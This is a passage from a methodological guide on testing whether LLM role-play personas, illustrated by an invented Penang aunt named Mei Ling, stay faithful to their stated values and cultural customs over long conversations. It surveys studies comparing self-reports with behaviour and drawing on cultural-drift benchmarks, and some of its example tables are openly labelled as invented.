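The message doesn't contain the words "security" or "tradition", because the model could simply match them to its profile. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) likewise requires its dilemmas to imply values through concrete worries instead of naming them. The niece says that the family is happy either way. Otherwise, fear of offending relatives would bring in conformity, and also security, since Schwartz counts harmony in relationships as part of it. She would enjoy both dinners equally, so pleasure doesn't decide the choice, and there is no deadline.

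In two other side branches, the niece asks whether it is worth keeping six months' rent in the bank and whether it is worth serving the old courses at a wedding. Mei Ling should say yes to both. If she dismisses either, she has lost that value, and we can learn little from her choice between the dinners about how she ranks the two values.

Since her profile doesn't rank the two, either dinner is in character, but the tester should still record her reason separately from her choice:

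| Reply | Choice | Reason | In character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten. Rent does not wait." | Savings | Security | Yes |
| "Forty. Grandma's way. You can save next year." | Banquet | Tradition | Yes |
| "Ten. My mother had ten. Enough." | Savings | Tradition | Yes |
| "Forty. Biggest party in Penang. Live a little." | Banquet | Excitement | No |

The third reply is what *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* calls "crossed", because its reason appeals to the value behind the other option. It is in character here, but a tester who counted only choices would record it as favoring security. The same tester would miss the problem with the fourth reply, which makes an acceptable choice but gives excitement as the reason.

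To turn the dilemma into a stricter test, the developer can write two versions of the profile. One adds "When security and tradition conflict, security comes first," and the other reverses the order. Each version answers ten times at turn 0 and ten times at turn 40, as does the model without a persona. Half of the answers come from a message that mentions the ten tables first, in case the model favours whichever option it reads first or last. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

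| Profile | Chose savings at turn 0 | Chose savings at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Security first | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tradition first | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A tester with only the security-first profile would report perfect fidelity at both points. Comparing the two profiles shows how much the written ranking matters:

influence of the ranking = share choosing savings when security comes first − share choosing savings when tradition comes first

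This difference falls from 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 at turn 0 to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 at turn 40. By then the model mostly recommends saving regardless of the profile, and the security-first Mei Ling still scores ten out of ten because her profile also favors saving.

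## Comparing what the persona says about itself with how it behaves

The easiest way to check Mei Ling's values at turn 40 is to ask, "Aunty, does security still matter more to you than excitement?" She will almost certainly say yes. Her answer is a *self-report*, a statement by the persona about itself. Her conduct is what she recommends, chooses or writes when a situation calls for that value.

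What a persona says about itself can differ from how it behaves, as it did over the August wedding. This happens because a direct question repeats the profile's words, so the model only has to find the matching line. If the niece asks how to divide her savings, nothing in her message points to that line, and forty turns of other conversation also affect the reply.

Standard questionnaires make this kind of matching easy. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether items measured particular values or personality traits. The models' average F1 score, where 1 is perfect recognition, was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four well-known questionnaires, but 0.09 when the items were replies to everyday requests and the replies expressed the same values and traits.

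The researchers then reworded the questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking "long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers before the rewording and 24% after. On the values questionnaire with forty portraits, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a smaller drop that could be chance. This suggests that obvious wording accounts for some of the consistency in models' answers, at least for personality.

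A persona profile can make the test even easier. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas from questionnaire scores and found that the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items. When such a persona takes the same questionnaire, its prompt already contains some of the answers.

### Eighteen turns about a working day

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how personas described themselves and how they behaved in the same conversations. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played adults with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits such as distractibility, restlessness and impulsiveness. In a fourth condition, the models had no profile. Each model described a typical working day to a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions.

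After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three model judges, who had not seen the profile, filled in the observer's version from the conversation so far. The 1,370 conversations gave these averages:

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
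| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No profile | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.38 | 1.79 |

For the high-trait persona, the self-report rose by 0.20 while the observers' rating fell by 3.50. The fall varied by model, from 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini. Claude's self-report rose by a point.

The gap between self-reports and observer ratings is harder to interpret than the change over time. Even without a profile, the models gave themselves about 15 points when the observers saw almost no sign of ADHD. Real people and their acquaintances also agree only moderately about ADHD, partly because an acquaintance can't see inner restlessness. A gap that widens while the self-report stays the same might therefore be evidence of drift, but a ten-point gap at turn 6 is not enough on its own.

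The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so each also rated conversations it had generated itself. To check the judges, five psychologists rated 20 accounts of a working day without knowing the persona. Their average ratings agreed very closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the psychologists read single accounts, not the long conversations in which the fall appeared.

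In those conversations, agreement among the three judges dropped from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Some of that drop is probably because an intraclass correlation compares the judges' disagreements with the spread of the scores, which narrows as the high-trait personas' scores fall. Still, the weaker agreement makes the size of that fall in scores less certain than its direction.

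Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer explanations besides a fading persona. The conversation may have moved to subjects that gave ADHD traits less chance to show, or the bland partner may have drawn out less behaviour of any kind. The judges may also treat long texts differently. They reread the whole conversation for each rating, so later ratings still included the early turns. If they weighted all turns equally, a drop from 17.5 to 14.0 would mean that turns 7 to 18 averaged about 12.3, and the table would understate the change.

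Under any of these explanations, the self-report is not a reliable measure of behavior. Whether the persona faded or just had fewer occasions to show, the questionnaire answers did not reflect the change in the text.

### Changing the answers without changing the conduct

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona changes a model's behavior at all. They gave 12 models either an agreeable persona or one with strong self-control. Besides answering questionnaires, the agreeable models gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user disagreed. The self-controlled models played a card game in which each card turned over could bring a reward or a penalty.

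The researchers then tried to tell from the results whether a persona had been in the prompt. They used logistic regression, in which a coefficient *β* translates into odds as follows:

change in the odds for each standard deviation = *e*^*β*

A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 52 (*β* = 3.95). For giving in to the user, the factor was 1.03 (*β* = 0.03), and it never exceeded about 1.4 (*β* = 0.32) across three ways of writing the persona. Behavior in the card game gave no indication of the self-controlled persona.

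But these tasks may not be fair tests of the personas. An agreeable person can hold firm on a moral question, and a disciplined person can take risks at cards. Even without personas, only about 24% of the links between a model's self-reported traits and its behavior were statistically significant, and barely half of those went in the same direction as in people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now.

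Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, partly answer both objections. They wrote short situations and kept only the 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire answers. They then gave 14 models, many of them newer, personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on a five-point trait scale. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed the target by an average of 0.12 when describing itself and 0.55 when making decisions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.31 and 0.54. Part of the difference may be noise, because even in people the correlations between decisions and questionnaire answers were only 0.21 to 0.54.

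Their work also shows why a small gap between self-report and conduct isn't enough. For models without personas, they averaged the squared gap over five personality traits:

gap = (1/5) Σᵢ (*K*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ)²

*K*ᵢ is the self-reported score for trait *i* and *D*ᵢ is the score from decisions. The gap between them was 0.445 for people and only 0.189 for the tiny model Qwen3-1.7B. The model's gap was small because it scored near the middle of the scale on almost everything. As with self-consistency, the two scores can agree and both be wrong in the same way, so both need comparing with the profile.

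The study by Song and colleagues comes closer to ordinary chatbot replies. It used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular values using ratings from 681 people. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. They then told seven models to be, for example, a man, a left-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey.

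A cosine measures the match between the two sets of shifts, with 0 meaning they are unrelated. The average was +0.60 on the forty-portrait questionnaire but −0.03 for the likelihood of the replies. The persona of someone over 80 scored 0.89 on the questionnaire and 0.05 on the replies. The personas changed which replies were likely, but not in the directions seen in the survey. Unsuitable replies don't fully explain this mismatch, because people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they found closest to their own thinking.

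These personas' profiles mentioned an age, sex, education or political leaning but no values, so the models had to guess the values. Mei Ling has an advantage because her profile states hers. The method also scores five replies written by someone else, so it could miss values that a model would express in its own words. The result is strongest as a warning about personas built from demographic labels and validated by questionnaire.

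### When a self-report does predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that the earlier tests asked the wrong questions. Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The paper therefore uses the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which the intention to perform an act best predicts it. Its questions specify a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, "I see myself as someone who is cautious" becomes a statement about intending to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

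The researchers tested 11 models, mostly without personas, and varied the temperature and the wording of the system prompt. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks. The best broad trait for each task managed no more than 0.07. But much of the advantage disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

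| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The models' stated intentions about giving in were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). The questionnaire had probably been acting as an instruction, much as a probe left in the main conversation acts as a reminder. If a tester asks Mei Ling about security and then asks her to divide some savings in the same branch, the first question may create the agreement the test is meant to detect.

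On a fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, the correlation was negative in both set-ups (−0.59 and −0.66). Models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to make more stereotyped associations. Answers to a specific question can therefore predict behaviour consistently, but in the opposite direction from what the model claims.

Adding personas didn't restore the link between self-reports and behavior. Thirty character descriptions made self-reports more stable across conversations in three-quarters of the model-task combinations. But with separate conversations, the correlation for giving in rose only to 0.09, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link across separate conversations, and they had it without personas too.

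Adding detail to the question doesn't always help either. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three open models play 50 personas who could each send some of their ten dollars to a stranger. The amount sent was tripled, and the stranger decided how much to return. Beforehand, the models ranked how traits such as age or openness would affect people's trust. Explaining the game before asking for the ranking lowered its typical correlation with the personas' play from 0.80 to 0.40 in two models and left the third almost unchanged. The questions were about people in general, not the persona's own next move, so the results don't refute Kocielnik and colleagues. They do show that a model can be given the context and still predict its own role-play badly.

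Asking Mei Ling about a particular act is therefore better than asking about her character, but it still can't replace watching what she does. The same seems to hold for models without an assigned persona. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models correctly identified their own most common way of handling everyday tasks on only 50.9% of the aspects tested, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### One trait in four kinds of task

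The most recent large test, *AgentPersonaBench*, leaves out self-description. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits and ran them on 20 models. Each persona had a profile with hundreds of details, and no task named the trait it tested.

One persona is a vegan who needs a meal, and the word "vegan" appears only in her profile. In the survey version, she answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat. In the chat version, an assistant keeps tempting her with animal products, for example by suggesting salmon for just one night. In the other two versions, she orders from a restaurant website or a desktop app, and a program checks what she bought.

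The best models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 84.7% of all tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 (82.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (82.1%). DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 50.5%. Current models therefore often act on a trait that nobody has mentioned, so personas affect more than what models say about themselves, contrary to what the older studies might suggest.

But this isn't true of every kind of task. Huang and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that existed in all four versions. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of them in any one version, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% in the survey version and 37.9% in all four. Of the scenarios that a model failed at least once, it failed 44% to 62% in exactly one version.

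Some decline is inevitable when a persona has to pass four tests instead of one. If Astra's failures were independent, multiplying its four pass rates would give

0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800 ≈ 0.52

Its actual 64.3% is higher, so its failures overlap more than they would by chance, and some scenarios are hard for it. Chance also affects individual verdicts. When two related models repeated the same tasks under identical conditions, 8% to 26% of the verdicts changed between runs. Astra's result changed between survey and chat in 19% of scenarios, which could be mostly noise.

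The gap between the survey and the app is harder to dismiss for the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 21.4 points lower in the app than in the survey (95% interval 10.2 to 29.9), and it failed 37 of the 120 scenarios it had passed in the survey. Some failures in an app come from clumsy clicking, but others are plainly failures of the persona. For example, when playing someone sceptical of social media, Astra and Opus 5.5 successfully set up a new device but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps on it.

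Consistency also depends on the type of trait. The typical model's pass rate on food preferences fell from 81.2% in the survey to 49.3% in chat, where the other speaker argued against them. Its pass rate on motivating values was 86.2% in the survey and 87.8% in chat, but 73.5% in the app. Mei Ling may therefore hold on to her love of security better than her taste in noodles when her niece argues with her, though these tasks were too short to show whether it would last for forty turns.

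Even the survey in this benchmark asks the persona to choose a dish, not to say whether she is vegan. The benchmark therefore compares different kinds of behaviour. One situation can't show that a trait guides a persona's behaviour generally.

### Pairing a question with a situation

A workable rule from these studies is to test each claim in the profile with one direct question about a particular kind of act and at least one situation in which the persona has to perform it. The situation must not name the trait or borrow the profile's words for it, and it must offer two plausible options, one that fits the claim and one that fits its opposite. The tester presents the question and the situation in separate side branches from the same point in the conversation, then compares each answer with the profile.

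The wedding dates and the satay dinner in Mei Ling's schedule already work as situations and only need a direct question beside them. Three of her other claims could be tested like this:

| Claim | Direct question | Situation | Conduct that breaks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security matters more than excitement | "If I came into some money, would you tell me to save it or have an adventure?" | "I have 20,000 ringgit. Fill in the amounts for me: fixed deposit, and a share in Jason's surf school." | More than half goes to the surf school |
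| Tradition matters more than excitement | "When you plan a wedding, do the old customs come before the fun?" | "We have one free half-hour before dinner. Write the line for the programme: tea ceremony or fire dancers?" | The fire dancers |
| Her tone is dry | "How do you usually talk to people?" | "How do I get candle wax out of a silk jacket?" | A gushing answer, however good the advice |

Asking for an amount can reveal a gradual change. If Mei Ling puts 18,000 ringgit in the bank at turn 0 and 11,000 at turn 40, she still passes, but she has moved a long way toward the surf school. The choice for the programme is a cruder measure because it has only two options, so a random answer would be right half the time. Random answers to three separate choices of this kind would all be right only one time in eight, so an important claim should be tested in several situations.

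As with the banquet, the tester should first try each situation with the ranking in the profile reversed. If Mei Ling still banks the money with the reversed ranking, the tester should make the surf school option on the form more tempting.

Suppose the tester runs the savings test ten times at each point and gets these invented results:

| Test | Turn 0 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mei Ling says she would tell her niece to save | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
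| Mei Ling puts most of the money in the bank | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| The model without a persona puts most of it in the bank | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A tester who asked only the direct question would report no drift. The second row shows that the persona's behavior has changed, and the third suggests that she now handles money much as the model would without her profile. If she had failed both tests at turn 40, the first thing to check would be whether the software was still sending her profile, since a model that can read it should easily answer the direct question correctly.

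## Testing cultural framing

Cultural tests of language models usually measure only one of three things: whether the model can recall facts about a culture, whether it answers surveys as members of that culture do, or whether it applies the culture's norms to a new situation. Only the third measures cultural framing, and models that do well on facts or surveys often do badly on it. Similarly, a person can know that many Chinese families avoid weddings in the seventh lunar month, tell a pollster that tradition matters to them, and still suggest a date in that month for their niece's wedding.

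### Knowing a custom and following it

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some of its questions ask about a taboo directly, such as "Can one give a green hat as a gift for a Chinese man?" (In China, a green hat implies that the man's wife is unfaithful.) Others hide the taboo in an ordinary request. For example, a user might ask for a card to go with the hat.

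In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76.1% of the direct questions correctly but gave a culturally offensive reply to 71.4% of the hidden ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 70.9% and 87.0%. All 12 models tested gave offensive replies to at least 67% of the hidden questions. Ordinary conversations would produce fewer offensive replies, because He and colleagues kept only requests that two model judges considered traps. The direct questions are also easy to guess because they are yes-or-no. Still, the gap between direct and hidden questions is the same one as in Mei Ling's August wedding.

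*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models follow local customs when choosing between two options and when writing their own advice, using 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which by local custom the host should open later. Told only the country, three open models picked the customary behaviour 76% to 87% of the time. When they wrote their own advice, it followed the custom only 58% to 75% of the time. The wedding probe in Mei Ling's schedule offers three dates, so her score on it may be too high. A harder version would ask her to write the invitation and choose any Saturday between mid-August and mid-September.

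Giving a model more clues about a user's culture doesn't necessarily make it adapt its replies. According to *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), leading models reliably infer a user's background from a conversation but don't adapt their replies to it unless the prompt guides them to reason about it.

Some failures come from missing knowledge, and a persona won't fix those. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas, including a professor and a widow, and found that the choice of persona changed frontier models' accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Following Mei Ling's rule requires knowing when the seventh lunar month falls in 2027, so the tester should ask the model for those dates in a separate conversation without a persona. If the model gets them wrong, an August wedding may only show that it can't convert lunar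 dates, and the developer can add the dates to the profile.

### The persona's culture and the user's

A cultural test can concern the character the model plays or the person it talks to. Suppose Mei Ling's Muslim neighbour is getting married on 14 August 2027 and asks her for help with the seating. The date falls in Ghost Month, so Mei Ling would not choose it herself, but she has no reason to object because Ghost Month isn't part of her neighbour's religion. The reply "Not my month. Your wedding, though. Put the aunties near the fan" respects the neighbour's culture and is consistent with Mei Ling's own. Recommending roast pork for the banquet would disregard the neighbour's culture, even though it would not contradict Mei Ling's profile.

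The most detailed study of culture over long conversations, *CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), concerns the user's culture. It tested ordinary assistants, not personas, for "cultural drift", in which an assistant weakens, replaces or contradicts a cultural requirement that still applies.

The CultureConverse-Long benchmark has 500 scenarios, 50 from each of ten East and Southeast Asian regions. Each scenario runs once in English and once in a local language, for up to 20 turns. As in *CultureConverse* (2026), the shorter benchmark it extends, a model plays the user and gradually reveals details of the user's background. The assistant sees only the conversation, not the scenario's list of norms and taboos. Coverage of individual communities can be thin. For example, only one scenario has a Malaysian Chinese user who is Taoist or Buddhist.

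### Anchors and hidden replies

The 500 scenarios contain 3,090 *cultural anchors*, about six each. An anchor is a checkable cultural requirement that applies at identifiable turns. An anchor for Mei Ling would be "Does not choose a wedding date from 2 to 31 August 2027." In the scenario plans, 60% of the anchors come up at more than one stage, so the test can show whether an assistant still respects a custom when it becomes relevant again.

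For each anchor and turn, GPT-5.5 first labels whether the anchor applies, unless the dataset already specifies this. Its input includes the anchor, the evidence for it, the user's message and any earlier dialogue it needs, but not the assistant's reply. Including the reply could let an assistant avoid the test by ignoring the custom. For example, if the niece asks for an invitation with a date and Mei Ling discusses only the lettering, GPT-5.5 might classify the turn as being about lettering and label the anchor as not applicable.

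If the anchor applies, GPT-5.5 reads the reply and gives one of five verdicts. Here is how they would work if the niece asked her aunt to choose between 14 August, 21 August and 4 September:

| Verdict | Reply | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "September. Nobody marries in the seventh month." | Maintained |
| Implicit | "Fourth of September. Bring an umbrella." | Maintained |
| Attenuated | "Any of them. Ask your mother." | Violated |
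| Replaced | "Any Saturday. Just not Friday the thirteenth." | Violated |
| Contradicted | "Fourteenth of August. Hall is cheap." | Violated |

The main score is the anchor maintenance rate:

maintenance rate = (anchor–turn pairs maintained) / (anchor–turn pairs where the anchor applies)

### Survival until the first violation

The maintenance rate is an average, so it doesn't show how long a custom lasts before the assistant first breaks it. For that, Zheng and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early:

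*Ŝ*(*r*) = ∏ⱼ≤ᵣ (1 − *d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

*Ŝ*(*r*) is the estimated chance that an anchor gets through its first *r* applicable turns without a violation. *n*ⱼ is the number of anchors that reach their *j*th applicable turn with no earlier violation, and *d*ⱼ is the number first violated at that turn. Only turns where the anchor applies are counted, so a wedding rule that comes up at turns 3, 9 and 18 has three applicable turns.

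Suppose we follow ten anchors. Two fail at their first applicable turn, one has its last applicable turn at turn 2 without having failed, and three fail at turn 3:

| Applicable turn | Anchors still in the test | First violations | Share that pass | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8/8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4/7 | 0.46 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival through three turns is 0.8 × 4/7, or about 0.46. It includes the two good turns from the anchor that left early and leaves that anchor out of the third. Counting the anchor as a failure would give 0.40, and counting it as a success would give 0.50.

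Survival is a strict measure because a single violation ends it, even if the assistant later returns to the custom. In 46.7% of the cases where Llama-3.1-8B violated an anchor in English, it was following that anchor again at the last applicable turn.

A judge's false alarms also add up over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies, an assistant that never breaks persona will appear to survive five turns only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the violations that human annotators found, but its F1 score of 0.696 implies that only about 59% of the violations it reported were real. The true survival rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

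### What memory changed, and what it didn't

Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce drift in two steps. They first gave the assistant an explicit memory, a set of structured notes that it updates after each turn. The notes record facts the user has confirmed, guesses about the user's culture with a confidence level, current constraints and open questions. They then trained the assistant with separate rewards for writing a reply, checking it against the notes and revising it where necessary. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

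| Language | Version | Anchors maintained | Five-turn survival | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 58.4% | 21.9% | 12.2% |
| English | With memory | 73.1% | 50.1% | 11.2% |
| English | With memory and further training | 75.3% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| Native | Original | 50.5% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Native | With memory | 75.3% | 38.4% | 12.0% |
| Native | With memory and further training | 76.9% | 40.6% | 7.5% |

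In English, memory raised five-turn survival by 28.2 percentage points but lowered contradictions by only one point, which could be due to chance. Most of its benefit came from reducing milder violations: customs that were weakened, omitted or replaced (those neither maintained nor contradicted) fell from 29.4% to 15.7% of cases. A note may remind the assistant that a custom matters but still leave it to infer what the custom forbids. Mei Ling's profile is a note of this kind, and it didn't prevent the August wedding.

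By contrast, the further training lowered contradictions by another four points (95% interval 2.7 to 5.3), while the extra three points of survival could be chance. In a comparison that rewarded only the final reply, the assistant maintained slightly more anchors in English but contradicted 11.1% of them. Testers should therefore report contradictions separately. "Ask your mother" and "Fourteenth of August" both lower the maintenance rate, but only the second contradicts an anchor, because it puts the wedding in Ghost Month.

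The memory step also included a short round of fine-tuning to teach the output format, so the notes may not explain all of the improvement. All three models in the study had only about 8 billion parameters, and larger models may contradict customs less often.

In the original versions, Llama's maintenance rate was 7.9 points lower in native languages than in English, but the rates for Qwen3-8B and SEA-LION-v4-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, hardly changed. Memory seems to have increased Llama's contradiction rate in native languages from 10.3% to 12.0%, perhaps because an assistant that brings up customs more often has more chances to get one wrong. If users will write to Mei Ling in Malay or Mandarin, the tester should run the test in those languages too.

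The contradiction figures are less certain than the maintenance rates. The judge's agreement with human annotators was good on whether a reply maintained an anchor (Cohen's kappa of 0.73) but lower on the five verdicts that the contradiction rate depends on (0.57). In English, the annotators unanimously judged the anchor applicable in only 13 of the 100 cases they checked. The same judge scored every version, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

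### Customs the user shows but doesn't state

Real users rarely list their customs. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) simulates 60 users from six cultures, each with 18 earlier conversations with an assistant. The users never name their culture but show it in how they talk and what they do, for instance by leaving a decision to an elder. Each user then asks 52 health questions taken from real forums, and a judge checks whether the answers suit that user's norms.

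Users from the same culture don't all follow the same norms. A user either holds a cultural value (*A* = 1) or doesn't (*A* = −1), and each norm depends on one or more values:

*μ*(*N*) = (1/|*V*|) Σᵥ *A*(*v*)

Here *V* is the set of values behind norm *N*. The user follows the norm if *μ* is positive, avoids it if *μ* is negative, and is neutral if *μ* is zero. One Afghan norm, hesitating to ask questions, depends on respect for authority and politeness. A user who holds both values follows it, a user who holds neither avoids it, and a user who holds only one is neutral. Two Afghan users can therefore need opposite answers, and an assistant that relied on their nationality would give one of them the wrong answer.

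GPT-5.2 did much better with norms that users avoided than with norms they followed:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Success with norms the user follows | Success with norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and a prompt to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The user's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

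Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the gap to a Western default. The first row supports this explanation, because a generic answer contains few customs and so suits people who avoid them. This baseline also shows that most of GPT-5.2's 51.7% does not reflect sensitivity to the user, since the earlier conversations added only 4.4 points.

Even with the norms stated, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accommodated only 26.7% of the norms users followed. When Arif and colleagues stated both the country and the relevant norm, their three models' advice followed the norm in 93% to 96% of cases. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Each scenario from Arif and colleagues involves a single norm, while a Chinese user in the health test follows almost eight on average, and the judge looks for all of them in one answer. A good answer to a question about a rash may not need to mention them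 all. The judge also agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. For Mei Ling, the comparison suggests a model can follow one clear rule in a short profile more easily than a long list of customs.

### Personas made from a nationality

Studies of a persona's own culture often start by assigning the persona a country. An early example, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), used GPT-3.5 to play people of different nationalities in groups of five. Each agent privately answered a question about international affairs, discussed it with the group, and then privately answered it again. Agents took part only if their first answer matched survey results from their assigned country.

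In debates, an agent that began alone against four others changed its answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes brought it into line with the group. Agents in unanimous groups also changed their answers 15% of the time, so part of the 46% is ordinary instability rather than peer pressure. Some agents switched nationality. For example, a Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent". This happened about once in 200 messages when the agents collaborated. It was rarer in debates, though Baltaji and colleagues give two conflicting figures, 0.018% and one in 2,000 (0.05%).

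GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but changes of opinion and changes of cultural identity should still be scored separately. A model playing a Spaniard can change its mind about Ukraine joining the European Union and stay in persona, but it has lost the persona if it starts speaking as a Frenchwoman.

A nationality can also turn into a cliché. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), agents from different countries discussed the same situations, and the Brazilian ones mentioned their background most often, at a rate of 57.9%. Coffee was a common theme, as in this remark: "Given my Brazilian background with coffee culture, I'm quite invested." A judge looking for cultural detail might reward that remark, although a Brazilian need not be interested in coffee.

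One way to test cultural framing is to give personas survey questions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) generated 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten cultural variables such as religiosity, trust and national pride. It asked them ten questions from the World Values Survey and found, for example, that happy, trusting personas clustered separately from unhappy, distrustful ones. But several of the questions cover the same subjects as the variables, so the profiles already contain some of the answers. This makes the result weak evidence that the model can interpret a new situation as the persona would.

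Survey scores also depend heavily on the wording and format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When prompted to answer as people from particular countries, the models differed from real people 6.14 times as much as people in different countries differed from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94.

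Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*seed + *σ*prompt) / *σ*culture

The numerator contains the standard deviations of a model's answers across repeated runs and across rewordings of the prompt. The denominator, *σ*culture, is the standard deviation of different models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the survey was supposed to detect. Because *σ*culture compares models rather than countries, the ratio doesn't directly measure how well a persona matches its country.

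Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about as far as some countries are from one another. The instruction in Mei Ling's profile to use a dry tone could therefore change her survey answers even if her customs stayed the same.

Better surveys would still describe populations rather than individuals. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country moves a model's answers toward those of people in that country. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that such answers fall short of the target and vary much less than real people's answers. Even an accurate average for Malaysia wouldn't determine what one retired tailor would say about a wedding hall.

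### Testing the wedding rule without stereotypes

A tester should score only norms that the profile states, not norms guessed from the persona's nationality. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn against turning anchors into rules for whole communities. Mei Ling's profile states one custom, so she has one cultural anchor. Some families also avoid swimming at night during Ghost Month, but if she sends her niece for an evening swim on 20 August, she doesn't contradict her profile. If she mentions burning paper offerings, the tester can accept that as a new detail but shouldn't give extra marks for it.

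To find out whether the model is following the profile or a stereotype, the tester can change the sentence about weddings and leave the rest alone:

| Sentence in the profile | Faithful response to 14 August | What the opposite response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "You will not hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month." | She refuses it | The rule didn't affect her choice |
| "You are happy to hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month." | She accepts it if it is the cheapest date | The model may be guessing from Penang or her age |
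| None | Either is in character | Nothing about fidelity, but it shows the model's default |

The second profile is a demanding test. When Arif and colleagues gave models a norm that contradicted the documented one for a country, Qwen-3.5-27B still gave the documented answer 43% of the time. This is desirable in an assistant giving factual advice, but it could lead a persona of an aunt in Penang, whose profile allows August weddings, to refuse one because other people there would.

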